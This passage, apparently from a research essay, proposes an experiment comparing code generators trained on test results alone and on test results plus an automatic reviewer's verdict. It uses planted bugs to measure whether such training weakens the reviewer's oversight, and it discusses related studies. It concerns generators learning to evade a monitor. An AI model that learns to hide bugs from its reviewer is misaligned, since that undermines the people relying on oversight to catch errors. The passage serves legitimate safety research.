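A direct experiment would train two copies of a generator on the same tasks, using test results as the reward for one and test results plus a reviewer's verdict for the other. To measure how much the reviewer adds to capability, researchers would score both copies with stronger tests that neither had trained on. To measure how much the training weakens oversight, they would insert known bugs into each copy's programs, as the CriticGPT contractors did, and compare how many the reviewer caught before and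 after training.

McAleese and colleagues found the comparison too expensive in 2024, when each version needed its own round of human ratings. An automatic reviewer removes that expense. Trębacz and colleagues had the necessary reviewer and generator, but they do not report training runs with and without the reviewer's verdict as a reward. RLAC provides the closest result described here, but it relies on a reference solution, which a reviewer of real pull requests usually lacks.
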